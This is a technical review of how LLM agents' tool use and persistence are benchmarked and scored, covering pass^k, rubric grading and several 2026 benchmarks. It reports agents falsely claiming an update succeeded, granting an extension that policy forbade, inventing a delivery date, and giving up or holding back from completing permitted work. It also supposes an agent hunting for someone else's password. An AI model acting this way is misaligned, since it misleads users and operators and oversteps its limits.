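# Measuring the general capabilities of LLM agents and their link to harm

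## What is measured and how it is scored

An LLM agent is a language model that works toward a goal by calling tools and reading their results over several steps. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text, an agent can search a database, edit a file or pay out a refund. Researchers measure agents by giving them tasks with known requirements, recording what they do and scoring the outcome. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of an agent: OpenAI's emphasizes working independently on the user's behalf, and Anthropic's emphasizes a model that directs its own process and use of tools. Both definitions fit a model that runs in a loop.

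### One refund, step by step

On 1 December a customer writes to tell an online computer shop that the fans in her new workstation do not start. She wants her money back. The shop accepts returns within 21 days of delivery.

The model begins with the shop's standing instructions (the system prompt), which contain the return policy and today's date. It also has the customer's message and a description of each tool: one fetches an order, another looks up shipments, another processes a return. The model then writes either a message or a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and a value for each of its arguments, such as the order number. Software around the model runs the call and adds the result to the text. The model reads the longer text and writes its next message or tool call. This repeats until it gives a final answer or reaches a limit on steps.

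That software is the harness, which also supplies any memory the agent has. *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a backbone model plus a harness. A score therefore measures the model and harness together, and the same model may score higher or lower in another harness.

The trajectory is the full record of one run's messages, tool calls, tool results and final answer. The end state is the condition of the shop's files and accounts when the agent stops. What the agent writes in the trajectory can differ from the end state. For example, it may write that a refund is on its way without having called the return tool.

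Such tasks are hard because the agent must act without direct access to the environment's hidden condition. *OmniaBench* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a test of general agents, uses s_t for that condition at step t and o_t for what the agent sees. The agent chooses its action a_t from the history (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, …, o_t) and never from s_t. In the refund task, the delivery date is in s_t from the start, but it enters the history only if the agent makes the call that fetches it.

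A grader then decides how well the run went. The grader can be a person, another language model (a model judge), or a program that checks the end state for one refund of the right amount, and all three make errors. People and model judges often work from a rubric, a written list of criteria such as "gives the correct delivery date" and "refunds only the workstation".

The rule for converting rubric results into a pass matters as much as the criteria. *OmniaBench* counts a rubric-graded task as passed only if the run meets every criterion, and tasks have ten criteria on average. An agent that meets each of ten criteria 95% of the time, independently, would pass about 60% of tasks. An agent can therefore have a low pass rate even when much of its work is mostly correct.

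### Five capabilities

The refund task requires all five general capabilities covered here, and an agent can fail it because of a weakness in any one of them.

*Accurate tool use* means choosing the right tool, giving it the right arguments and reading the result correctly. For example, an agent fails if it calls the return tool with the price of the whole order when only the workstation is faulty.

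*Persistence toward a goal* means continuing through obstacles, without switching to a different goal, until the agent reaches the goal or has good reason to think it unreachable. An agent would fail at this if its shipment search returned nothing and it then told the customer to contact the warehouse. Surge AI, a company that builds training and test environments for AI developers, published a real example. GPT-5.2 was asked to find a shop's most popular motherboard using a search tool that returned at most ten orders per call. It said the count was impossible and referred the user to a colleague. Claude Opus 4.6 got the count by repeating the search over earlier and earlier dates.

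*Reconciling conflicting information* means noticing that sources disagree, then finding a reason to prefer one or reporting the disagreement. Suppose a note on the order gives 5 November as the delivery date and the carrier's scan gives 13 November. An agent that relies on the note because it came up first will refuse a return that the policy allows.

*Adherence to context* means acting on the instructions, limits and facts in the current conversation, including those from many steps back. If the system prompt requires a manager's approval for refunds above $1,000 and the agent refunds $2,400 without it, the agent has failed to adhere to context, even if the customer was owed the money.

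*Grounding in knowledge* means that a source or established fact supports what the agent says or does. The refund agent lacks this grounding when it states a delivery date that no record contains. In another of Surge AI's published runs, Gemini 3 Flash received an order record marked "delivered" with no date. It told the customer that her computer had arrived on 5 November and that the return window had closed. It had apparently taken the date from the shipment's identifier, ship-251105-676. The computer had actually arrived on 13 November, 18 days before the request, so she was entitled to return it.

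### What an agent can do, tends to do and does every time

Capability is what an agent can do when asked to. Propensity is what it tends to do when it has a choice. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably it performs, as distinct from its average success.

An agent has the capability to find a delivery date if, when told only to find it, it succeeds in 99 of 100 runs. If the same agent is given the customer's full message and can either look the date up or answer from the order record, it might skip the lookup in a third of runs. That tendency is a propensity, and more practice at lookups may not change it. Reliability concerns whether the same customer would get the same answer on different days, or after wording her complaint differently.

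Most agent tests set a whole task and count successes, which mixes all of this together and makes it hard to tell why an agent failed. For example, GPT-5.2 gave up at the ten-order limit, although the workaround needed only the date filters it had already used in the same searches. The failure therefore looks more like a tendency to stop early than an inability, but a single run isn't enough to establish which it was.

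The simplest score is mean success: the share of runs that pass, averaged over tasks. Two other measures apply when each task gets several runs. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. If every run succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt at a task, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds (pass@5) is 99.999%, and the chance that all five succeed (pass^5) is 59%. Pass@5 suits a programmer who can test five proposed fixes and keep the one that works, while a shop that gets the same request from five customers needs pass^5, because each customer needs a correct result.

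*EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) traces pass^k to the customer-service test τ-bench and its successor. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a 2026 paper on measuring consistency, favours τ-bench because its long dialogues give errors time to accumulate. The measure is still used, for instance in *T1-Bench* (2026), though some papers write pass@k when they mean success on all k runs.

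In practice nobody knows p. Researchers run a task n times, count c successes and estimate

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the chance that k different runs, drawn at random from the n on record, are all successes. With nine successes in ten runs and k = 5 it gives 126/252, or 50%. This is lower than 59% because 59% assumes that the true rate is exactly 90%, and nine out of ten is only a sample. Raising the observed share to the fifth power overstates pass^5 on average, while the fraction comes out right on average. The matching estimate for pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k).

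Pass^5 also depends on how failures are distributed across tasks. One agent might succeed 90% of the time on every task, while another might always succeed on nine out of ten tasks and always fail the tenth. Both have a mean success rate of 90%, but pass^5 averaged over tasks is 59% for the first agent and 90% for the second. An operator could learn which tasks the second agent fails and avoid giving it those.

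### Surge AI's study of a simulated shop

*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI, January 2026) is the most direct attempt to infer a set of capabilities from agents' failures. It tested models as customer-support agents in CoreCraft, a simulated online retailer of computer parts with customers, employees, products, orders and support tickets. People with customer-support experience wrote the 150 tasks, which ranged from answering "How many refunds were there in July 2025?" to finding the cheapest fix for a set of incompatible parts.

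Every model received the same system prompt, the same tool descriptions and the task as a single message, with no limit on tool calls. A model judge graded the final answer or completed action against detailed human-written rubrics. Expert evaluators then sorted the failed trajectories by type.

GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 61%, followed by GPT-5 at 57%. With 150 tasks, the standard error of a score near 60% is about four points, so this gap is weak evidence that GPT-5.2 is better. The gains between generations were far larger. Gemini 3 Pro scored 40%, up from 19% for its predecessor, and Amazon's Nova 2 Pro scored 27%, up from 4%.

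Ritchie and colleagues derived five levels from the failures and present them as a pyramid with tool use at the base. One task was to find gold- and platinum-tier customers with outstanding high-priority tickets. Nova 1 Pro entered "gold" as a customer's ID number. GPT-4o found the right customers but then put "high" in the tool's *status* argument instead of its *priority* argument.

Planning and goal formation comes next. In one task, after a product recall, the agent had to list customers who had ordered a certain motherboard in August. This takes one search for the product's ID and another for the orders that contain it. Nova 1 Pro and Mistral Medium skipped the first search and passed the product's name as its ID. According to Surge AI's own post on the first nine models, GPT-4o found the ID but searched only for fulfilled orders, although the task also asked for paid and pending ones.

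The middle level, adaptability, means changing the plan when a step goes wrong. In one example, a customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", a brand the shop's database stored as "VortexLabs". Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max searched for the name with the space, found nothing and reported that the shop did not carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also found nothing, but it then tried other searches.

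Groundedness in this scheme covers keeping track of the current context and not inventing things. The system prompt gave the date as September 2025, but Kimi K2 Turbo searched for orders from August 2024 and then labelled them as 2025 in its answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked up a customer with a made-up email address, though it recovered when the search failed.

Common-sense reasoning is at the top. In one task, GPT-5 had to find the tickets that belonged under "returns". It missed one from a parent who wanted a refund for a child's purchase and mentioned that the package had arrived a few hours earlier. The ticket was a return because the parent had the goods and wanted the money back. In another task, a customer asked for a graphics card under $900 and added that the name on her account should be Sarah Kim. GPT-5 took this as a request to change the account name, but she was identifying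 herself.

Ritchie and colleagues report that weaker models failed mostly at the two lowest levels and stronger models mostly at the two highest. They leave counts per level to future work and don't report how often two evaluators assigned the same failure to the same level.

The 61% dates from December 2025 and covers no model released since. On 28 November 2026, three newer models had scores on Surge AI's *EnterpriseBench*, a leaderboard that uses the same shop but newer tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 68.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 43.6%. These scores are not comparable with the 61%, because GPT-5.2 itself scores 42.6% on that leaderboard. Gemini 3 Pro likewise scored 40% in the January study but 14.4% on the newer tasks in the paper that Mehta and colleagues published a month later. The best score on the newer tasks was 30.8% in February, so models have improved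 on them a great deal since then.

### Other ways to cut it

Two other groups of researchers divide the same behaviour differently, and their schemes match the five capabilities only roughly. Yehudai and colleagues use four abilities: planning, tool use, self-reflection and memory. *AgentOmnia* (2026), a training framework from Huawei Cloud's post-training team and the companion work to *OmniaBench*, has ten dimensions. Five apply to any task: understanding it, planning and deciding, keeping track of its state, working with the user, and staying reliable and safe. The other five are kinds of work: gathering information, using tools, writing and running code, analysing data, and handling office documents. The team designed the list by hand, with reference to existing benchmarks, and did not rank the dimensions.

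| Capability | Level in Ritchie and colleagues | Nearest dimensions in *AgentOmnia* |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate tool use | Tool use | Tool use; code and programmatic operations |
| Persistence toward a goal | Planning; adaptability | Planning and decision making; reliability and safety |
| Reconciling conflicting information | None of its own | Data analysis, in part |
| Adherence to context | Groundedness | Task understanding; state management |
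| Grounding in knowledge | Groundedness; common-sense reasoning | Information gathering |

The third row shows a disagreement about what is being tested. *AgentOmnia* puts "multi-source inconsistency" on a separate list of eight sources of difficulty. On that view, conflicting records make any task harder, and there may be no single skill of reconciling them. Common sense, the top level of the Surge pyramid, is not a separate dimension among the ten.

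Breaking a total score down by type of task is still worthwhile because the total can hide large differences between models. In *OmniaBench*'s tests from June and July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 57.1% of all tasks and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 passed 56.8%. But on the 60 tasks about scheduling, allocation and similar problems, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 65% and GLM-5.2 passed 27%, a difference that would decide which model to buy for a logistics desk.

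Scores by capability are less informative than they seem. Each task in *OmniaBench* has several capability labels and counts toward all of them, so an agent that calls every tool correctly but fails because it planned badly gets a lower score for tool use as well as planning.

### Why a list of capabilities is a hypothesis

Gemini 3 Flash's wrong delivery date, described above as a failure of grounding, was also a failure of tool use, because the agent never called the shipment search that held the answer. One could equally call it a lack of persistence, since the agent stopped at an incomplete record. All three descriptions are true of the same run, but anyone compiling a table of failures has to choose one.

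Researchers have tried to make the choice less arbitrary by looking for the step where a run went wrong. *HPFA* (2026), a method for finding this step, defines the root cause as the earliest step that, if replaced, might let the run succeed when continued from there. Later steps may be repairable too, but the definition treats them as consequences by convention. Applying any such definition by hand is slow, and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls the labels costly and often ambiguous because finding the decisive step can take expert knowledge of the task.

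Model judges do not remove the ambiguity. *ReCast* (2026) used three of them (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6) to identify the root-cause step in 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed on 766 runs, about half. Two of the three agreed on another 346, and humans reviewed the remaining 384. These figures measure agreement only on where a run failed, and judges who choose the same step may still disagree about which capability was missing there.

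Agents sometimes fail a task because the test itself is flawed. According to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page, part of a public leaderboard for agents, 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. A reader who sorts failures on these tasks by capability may attribute weaknesses to an agent that did nothing wrong.

The pyramid itself can also be misleading, because an early failure ends the useful part of a run and hides any weakness that would have shown up later. Suppose every task needs a correct tool call and then a common-sense inference. Models A and B both get the inference right half the time, but A makes the tool call correctly in 50% of tasks and B in 98%. Out of 100 tasks, A fails 50 at the tool call and 25 at the inference, while B fails 2 at the tool call and 49 at the inference. Anyone who sorted these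 failures by type would conclude that A's main weakness is tool use and B's is common sense, even though both models are equally poor at the inference.

Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that earlier failures can mask later ones, since weaker models rarely met a task where common sense was the obstacle because they had already failed. Some of the pyramid's shape could therefore come from the order in which tasks require each ability, though they do not draw this conclusion. The levels may still be right. *OmniaBench* used different categories and found a similar pattern in a strong model. Planning and decomposition made up 36.7% of Claude Opus 4.7's errors, and direct tool-use errors made up a much smaller share. The support is modest because counting errors from trajectories is open to the same masking.

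The levels also depend on the judgment of the people who defined them. GPT-4o put "high" in the status argument, and Mistral Medium put a product name in the ID argument. Both errors are wrong values in a tool call, but Surge AI's post classifies the first as a tool use failure and the second as a planning failure, reasoning that Mistral Medium had failed to see that it needed an earlier search. That interpretation is sensible, but it comes from the same people who proposed the categories and supplied the examples. The post calls the hierarchy "only a first approximation".

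In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is named for. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the idea to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl about traits, such as personality, that can't be observed directly. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) explains that a test can fall short by leaving out part of the quality or by responding to something irrelevant. CoreCraft can be criticized on both counts, because customer support for computer parts covers only a narrow part of "groundedness", and the VortexLabs task's measure of adaptability depends partly on one database's spelling.

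For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In 61.2% of the articles, the benchmark tested a composite of several abilities, and the reviewers give "agentic capabilities" as one example.

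A list of capabilities can be tested. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues for Cronbach and Meehl's approach, which is to state in advance how a capability should relate to others and then check whether the scores match. If groundedness is a single capability, models that do well on one test of it should do well on another, and scores on the two tests should correlate more closely with each other than either set does with scores on a test of tool use. Ritchie and colleagues did not run such a check.

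Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of a composite ability separately. For the refund agent, a tester could put the correct delivery date into the order record and run the task again. If the agent now approves the return, it can apply the 21-day rule, and its original failure was in getting the date. If it still refuses, better searching would not have led it to approve the return.

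## Tool-use accuracy, from a correct call to a correct result

Tool use is the easiest of the five capabilities to measure in parts, because every call leaves a written record. Many tests check that record to see whether the agent called the right tool with the right arguments. Others ignore the record and check what the calls did to the database. The same run can pass one kind of test and fail the other, so a "tool use" score is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of test produced it.

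### The steps of a tool call

Suppose a guest asks a hotel's support agent for a quiet room. The agent has to decide whether it needs a tool, choose one, fill in the arguments, put its calls in a workable order, read the results, recover if a call fails, and check the booking at the end.

| Step | Typical failure | What detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to call | The agent looks up something it could answer directly, or guesses at something it should look up | Comparison with the same model's answers when it has no tools |
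| Choose the tool | It opens a new ticket when it should change the booking | Comparison of tool names with a reference solution |
| Fill the arguments | It enters a phone number where the tool expects a contact ID | Comparison of arguments with a reference; the tool's error message |
| Order the calls | It updates a record before looking up the record's ID | The position of the first call that could not run |
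| Read the result | It overlooks a limit that a lookup returned | Comparison of the final database with the required one |
| Recover from an error | It carries on as if the failed call had worked | The share of runs that succeed after a failed call |
| Check the outcome | It reports a change that never took place | How often it rereads a record after changing it |

The last three steps often go wrong together. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) includes a run in which a bank employee with read-only access to an admin panel asked for write access. The agent confirmed that his job entitled him to it and told the access system to grant the new level. The system refused because he already had access to that application. The agent should have removed the old access and then granted the new one, but instead it told him the update had gone through.

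### Calling, asking and declining

Agents often call tools they do not need. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces When2Tool, a set of 18 small environments with tasks at three levels of difficulty. The hard tasks, such as questions about invented people, are almost impossible without a tool. Most models can do the easy ones, such as naming the capital of France or multiplying 235 by 48, without a tool. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks.

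Telling a model that tools were expensive led it to make fewer calls, but some of the calls it dropped were needed. For Qwen3-4B, cutting one call per task lowered accuracy by 17 points on easy tasks and 42 points on hard ones. Making the model reason first about whether it needed a tool improved accuracy in some cases and sharply lowered it in others. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because the model wrote that it would call a tool and then never produced a valid call.

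Models seem to contain the information they need to make better decisions about when to use a tool. Sun and colleagues labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed it without one. They then trained a linear classifier to predict that label from the model's internal activations just before it answered. Given one task that needed a tool and one that did not, the classifier ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. It still achieved 83% to 96% among tasks of the same difficulty level, which suggests it was not merely detecting tasks that look hard, for instance because they contain long numbers. When the researchers used the classifier's prediction to set the opening sentence of the model's reply (such as "I need to use a tool for this question"), tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%. All six models came from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, which are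 well behind current agents, so the size of the problem today is uncertain.

An unnecessary lookup usually wastes a little time and money, but an agent that guesses when it should have asked can change the wrong record. Some tasks on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a long-running test of tool calls, therefore leave out an argument or a function that the agent needs. Li and colleagues' ThinkingBox test has a simulated customer who gives facts such as a booking reference only when the agent asks. In other ThinkingBox tasks, the agent should decline because company policy forbids what the customer wants.

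An agent can also be too reluctant to act. *LiveClawBench* (Long, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested personal-assistant agents on jobs that spanned email, calendars and files. The paper reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 could work out the right action and then stop before sending the email or submitting the form, and suggests that training for caution is the cause. Stopping there lowers the score on a test that requires a completed change, though some users would prefer it.

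### Matching calls against a reference

Call matching compares the agent's calls with those in a reference solution. *Precision* (P) is the share of the agent's calls that appear in the reference, and *recall* (R) is the share of the reference calls that the agent made. *F1* combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

*T1-Bench*, which covers travel, dining and leisure bookings in 25 domains, compares the agent's calls with reference calls, first by tool name and then by arguments. To compare arguments, it pairs each reference call with the agent's call of the same name that shares the most values. It also runs every reference call and checks whether an identical output appears anywhere in the agent's run. A run passes only if it has perfect recall for both names and arguments and contains every reference output.

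Claude Opus 4.6 had an F1 of 93% for tool names and 90% for arguments, and it reproduced 79% of the reference outputs. But it had a 34% chance of passing a task in all three runs. The best model on that measure, Google's Gemma 4 31B, reached 41%. Much of the drop from call accuracy to task success occurs because one bad argument fails the whole run.

The more serious problem is that a good solution may differ from the reference. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, the source of the quiet-room request, gives a four-call reference: fetch the booking, fetch the customer's profile, modify the booking, update the support ticket. An agent might instead read the ticket first, fetch the booking, repeat that fetch after a temporary error, skip the profile because it doesn't need it, and then make both changes correctly. The guest gets the right booking,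 but only three of the agent's five calls match the reference, which gives a precision of 60%, a recall of 75% and an F1 of 67%.

The reverse happened in a run that Li and colleagues published. Maria, a car-insurance customer, was seven days late with a $210 payment and asked for an extension. The agent looked up her account and policy, confirmed her date of birth and fetched her payment history, which showed two extensions in the past 12 months, the maximum for customers in her tier. The agent wrote "2 prior arrangements in 12 months" in the support ticket, but then granted a third extension, marked the ticket as solved and told her the extension was approved. Every call was valid and succeeded, but the company's records now contained an extension that its policy did not allow.

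Suppose the reference for Maria's task contained seven of the agent's eight calls, leaving out the one that granted the extension. The agent's tool names would then have a recall of 100%, a precision of 88% and an F1 of 93%. The run that broke the policy would score far higher than the one that got the hotel booking right. A pass rule based on recall, like that of *T1-Bench*, would not count the extra call as an error, because calls outside the reference don't affect recall.

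Call matching is still useful because it shows which argument was wrong, which a failed database comparison may not. It can also verify steps that leave no trace in the database. For example, if an agent changes the right booking, the final database may look the same whether or not the agent first confirmed the user's identity.

### Checking the end state

End-state checking compares the database after the run with the one the task requires. The τ-bench family of customer-service tests established this approach for conversations in which the agent must follow a policy. *Agent-Diff* (2026) applies it to workplace software such as Slack and Google Calendar by comparing snapshots from before and after the run.

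ThinkingBox has 507 tasks in five fictional companies: an online shop, a hotel-booking firm, a car insurer, and the internal help desks of a bank and a consultancy. The agent gets the company's policy, of 945 to 3,684 words, and about 30 tools. Every run starts from a fresh copy of the same records. When it ends, a program compares the final records with the required ones and fails the run for any wrong, missing or extra change, including unauthorised side effects. In 30 tasks, a model judge also answers a yes-or-no question about the agent's final message, such as whether it told the guest that a quiet room was not guaranteed. As in *OmniaBench*, a single failed check fails the run.

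Li and colleagues ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task, which comes to 10,140 runs per model. These are the results for six of them:

| Model | Average success | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 |
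| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 54 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are statistically tied on average success, but Opus 5 had nearly twice as many tasks that it passed on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra always passed or always failed 378 of the 507 tasks. Kimi-K3 had almost the same average as Astra, but it solved all but 31 tasks at least once and only 68 consistently. Astra's failures are therefore much easier to plan for.

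The number of tasks passed in all 20 runs is a better guide here than Li and colleagues' pass^20 figures, which tend to be too high because they raise observed success rates to the twentieth power. GPT-5.4's pass^20 figure is 30.6%, but it passed only 25.2% of tasks in all 20 runs.

A separate analysis of 79,853 failed runs by 12 models shows that valid calls are weak evidence of a correct result. In 81% of the failures, the agent ended the conversation cleanly and made at least one call meant to change a record. In 67%, the last tool result also contained no explicit error, so a grader that checked only these three signs would have accepted those runs. The database comparison showed a wrong value in 78% of the failed runs, an extra change in 43% and a missing change in 25%.

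Li and colleagues also sorted failures by type and labelled 80% of them, averaged over models, as "tool usage". The label covers any run in which the agent did not recover from an error, a failed precondition or an unsuccessful lookup, so it is not limited to malformed calls. It also takes precedence over the other labels. If an agent misreads a policy and also has a failed lookup it didn't recover from, the run counts only as a tool-usage failure, which makes the 80% a poor guide to how often agents misread policies.

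The test has its own weaknesses. In 477 of the tasks, nothing checks what the agent tells the customer, so an agent could make the right change, describe it wrongly and still pass. Each task accepts only one end state as correct, and some of these are demanding. In one run, a customer asked for an update on her ticket about a missing package. The agent found the ticket and reported its status accurately, and she thanked it. The run failed because the agent didn't put the ticket on hold while the carrier investigated, as the shop's policy required.

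The simulated customer is another source of error. Li and colleagues had two model judges check 19,390 of its replies for claims that nothing in the task supported, and the judges flagged 6.3%. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of the flagged replies, so the true rate may be lower. The judges flagged 24% of replies in conversations with GPT-5.2 but under 2% in those with Claude Opus 5. If some agents' questions lead to more invented answers, those agents face a slightly different test.

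Settings also affect scores. Most agents, including GPT-6 Astra, had a limit of 4,096 tokens per response and ran at medium reasoning effort, which may partly explain why Astra ranked below GPT-5.4. Training on similar tasks helps too. Qwen3.8-27B's average rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, above GPT-6 Astra's, after training on a pool of 187 separate ThinkingBox tasks. How much of that gain would carry over to a company with different tools is unclear.

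### Exact matches on larger jobs

A typical task in *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) changes far more records. Tasks require 25 database changes on average and as many as 221. The benchmark has 323 tasks, set in simulated versions of three Tencent products: a video game, a music service and a meeting planner. A typical request is to put every unavailable song among a user's favourites into a playlist. The agent has to page through the whole list, because there is no partial credit and missing one song fails the task.

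Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the tasks and produced the answer key by making the required changes directly in the database. GPT-5.5, GLM-5.1 and Opus 4.7 then attempted each task with the same direct database access, and a task could stay only if at least two of them reproduced the changes. The agents under test get only the product's ordinary tools, such as song search.

Zheng and colleagues ran 11 models three times per task at their highest reasoning settings. Kimi-K3 did best, averaging a 73.8% success rate and passing 58.8% of tasks in all three runs. GPT-5.5 followed at 72.0% and 57.6%, and Claude Opus 4.8 at 68.8% and 50.8%.

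They then repeated the test with one extra tool, which let agents write short programs that call the other tools. Every model improved. Opus 4.8 rose to 81.1% and took first place, while Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 42.6% to 62.5%. The average number of tool calls per task fell from 60 to 16, since one program can loop through a whole list. Some of the original failures therefore came from agents losing track over dozens of separate calls. Scores rose most on tasks that involved filtering by several conditions, by 10.6 points, and least on tasks that depended on an exact threshold, by 7.6 points. Because code helped on the threshold tasks too, bookkeeping errors can't be cleanly separated from errors of judgment.

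The tasks are private to keep developers from training on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the answer key, which language models wrote and validated.

### Measuring what happens along the way

An end state does not show how the agent got there. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) looks for the first call in a run that could not be carried out. A call is executable if the tool exists, the arguments fit the tool's specification, any value the call refers to is available, and the current state of the system allows the call. For a run of T calls, the *first-error depth* is the position of the first non-executable call, or T + 1 if there is none. The *trajectory executability rate* is the share of runs with no such call. Among runs that do have one, the *recovery rate* is the share that still succeed.

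In one of their examples, an agent has to delete a contact. It first enters the contact's phone number as the ID, so the system rejects the call and changes nothing. The agent then searches for the number, gets the real ID and deletes the contact. The first-error depth is 1, and the run counts as a recovery. An agent that searched first would reach the same end state without an error.

Overall success combines the two kinds of run. If q is the executability rate, s the success rate of runs without an invalid call and r the recovery rate, then

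success = q·s + (1 − q)·r.

In one experiment, Llama 4 Maverick wrote a plan for each of 200 tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard and then followed it. Every call was valid in only 10 runs, all of which succeeded. Of the other 190 runs, 138 also succeeded. The overall success rate was 74%, but 93% of the successful runs included at least one invalid call.

The harness had a large effect on both measures. On the same 200 tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 61% of the time when it alternated between reasoning and acting. With a plan to follow, it succeeded 94% of the time, but its executability rate, the share of runs with no invalid calls, was only 47%. When a model also checked the plan before the agent acted on it, success stayed at 94% and the executability rate rose to 94%. Success rates alone would not distinguish the last two setups.

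Whether the difference matters depends on the tools. A rejected call does no harm if the system leaves everything unchanged, as it did with the contact. The difference matters more if each attempt costs money, or if the system would accept a wrong ID that belongs to someone else.

The recovery rate can mislead when errors are rare. GPT-5.4 with the checked plan had a recovery rate of zero on the Berkeley tasks, but only 12 of its 200 runs contained an invalid call. Rezaeian and colleagues found no clear improvement from checking plans in advance on 164 airline and retail tasks from τ³-bench, the latest in the τ-bench family, and one version of the method added about three minutes per task. They suggest that plans become outdated on these tasks because the customer's replies keep changing the situation.

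The τ³-bench results also show that valid calls do not guarantee a correct result. Without a plan, 95% of GPT-5.4's runs had no invalid call, but no setup with that model succeeded on more than 51% of tasks. So at least 44% of the runs without a plan failed without making an invalid call.

Long and colleagues ran 17 models three times on 134 tasks and correlated each model's habits with its score. Models that repeated themselves in loops scored lower (r = −0.58), as did models that changed things without inspecting them first (−0.37). Planning steps were associated with higher scores (+0.48), as were recovering well from errors (+0.36) and rechecking results before finishing (+0.35). With 17 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.48 in size to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level. The correlation for looping exceeds that threshold and the one for planning is right at it,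 but the other three could be due to chance. The correlations also don't show that making an agent recheck its work would raise its score, because stronger models may simply do more of everything that helps.

### Which tests still separate models

Scores for tool-name matching are close to the maximum. On *T1-Bench*, seven of 12 models have an F1 above 90%, and the smallest Gemma 4 model is three points behind Claude Opus 4.6. The multi-turn tasks of the Berkeley leaderboard are also nearly solved under a good harness, as the older GPT-4.1 reached 96% on the sample of 200 when a model checked its plans. The easy tasks in LiveClawBench also leave little room for improvement, with a best average score of 95.6 out of 100.

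Tests that require a correct result over a whole job have more room left.

| Test | Best average result | Best share of tasks passed in every run |
|---|---|---|
| ThinkingBox | 66.5% (Claude Opus 5) | 47.5% of tasks, 20 runs (Claude Opus 5) |
| E-Bench | 73.8% (Kimi-K3) | 58.8%, three runs (Kimi-K3) |
| E-Bench with code | 81.1% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 68.7%, three runs (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| LiveClawBench | 76.0 out of 100 (Kimi-K2.7-Code) | 53.7%, three runs (GPT-5.5) |

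The rows are not directly comparable, because passing 20 runs is much harder than passing three and LiveClawBench gives partial credit. No model averaged above 28 on LiveClawBench's 19 hardest tasks. The newest models in the table's sources are Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, both in ThinkingBox. Their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, may well have narrowed the gap.

The ranking of models also depends on the test. On *T1-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.6 passes 34% of tasks in all three runs, compared with 21% for GPT-5.4. On ThinkingBox, GPT-5.4 averages 65% and Opus 4.6 averages 32%. The tests differ in domain, harness and scoring method, so scoring may not fully explain the reversal. But a buyer's choice between the two models would depend on which test they took as a general measure of tool use.

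## Persistence, or staying with a task and keeping its goal

An agent can make every tool call correctly and still fail because it stops halfway or drifts into a different task. Researchers use "persistence" for several distinct qualities, and an agent can have one without the others. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) uses it for whether an agent's goals, memory and access rights survive interruptions, which depends more on software design than on behaviour.

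### What the word covers

Suppose an agent has to check 200 supplier invoices for double payments. *Staying at work* means continuing until it has checked all 200. An agent that checks 60 and reports the job finished has failed at this.

An agent told to look for double payments *keeps its goal* if it is still looking for them after a dozen emails from suppliers asking to be paid faster. If it starts approving invoices to clear the backlog, it is still working but has switched to a different goal.

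*Using its abilities* means that an agent applies the skills it shows elsewhere to the current task. For example, an agent that reads scanned invoices well when asked to might look for duplicate invoices by comparing only the file names. It will miss duplicates, even though it has neither stopped working nor changed its goal.

The opposite fault is *over-persistence*. Say 12 of the invoices are in a folder that the agent has no permission to open. It should check the other 188 and ask for access. An over-persistent agent keeps retrying the folder or looks for someone else's password. A test with only solvable tasks cannot detect this fault, and may reward the habits that lead to it.

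### How small error rates add up

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired, its chance of completing t steps without a mistake is p^t. At 99% per step, the chance over 100 steps is 0.99^100, or 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 90%.

Setting p^t equal to a required success rate s and solving for t gives the longest task that the agent can complete at that rate:

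t = ln(s) / ln(p).

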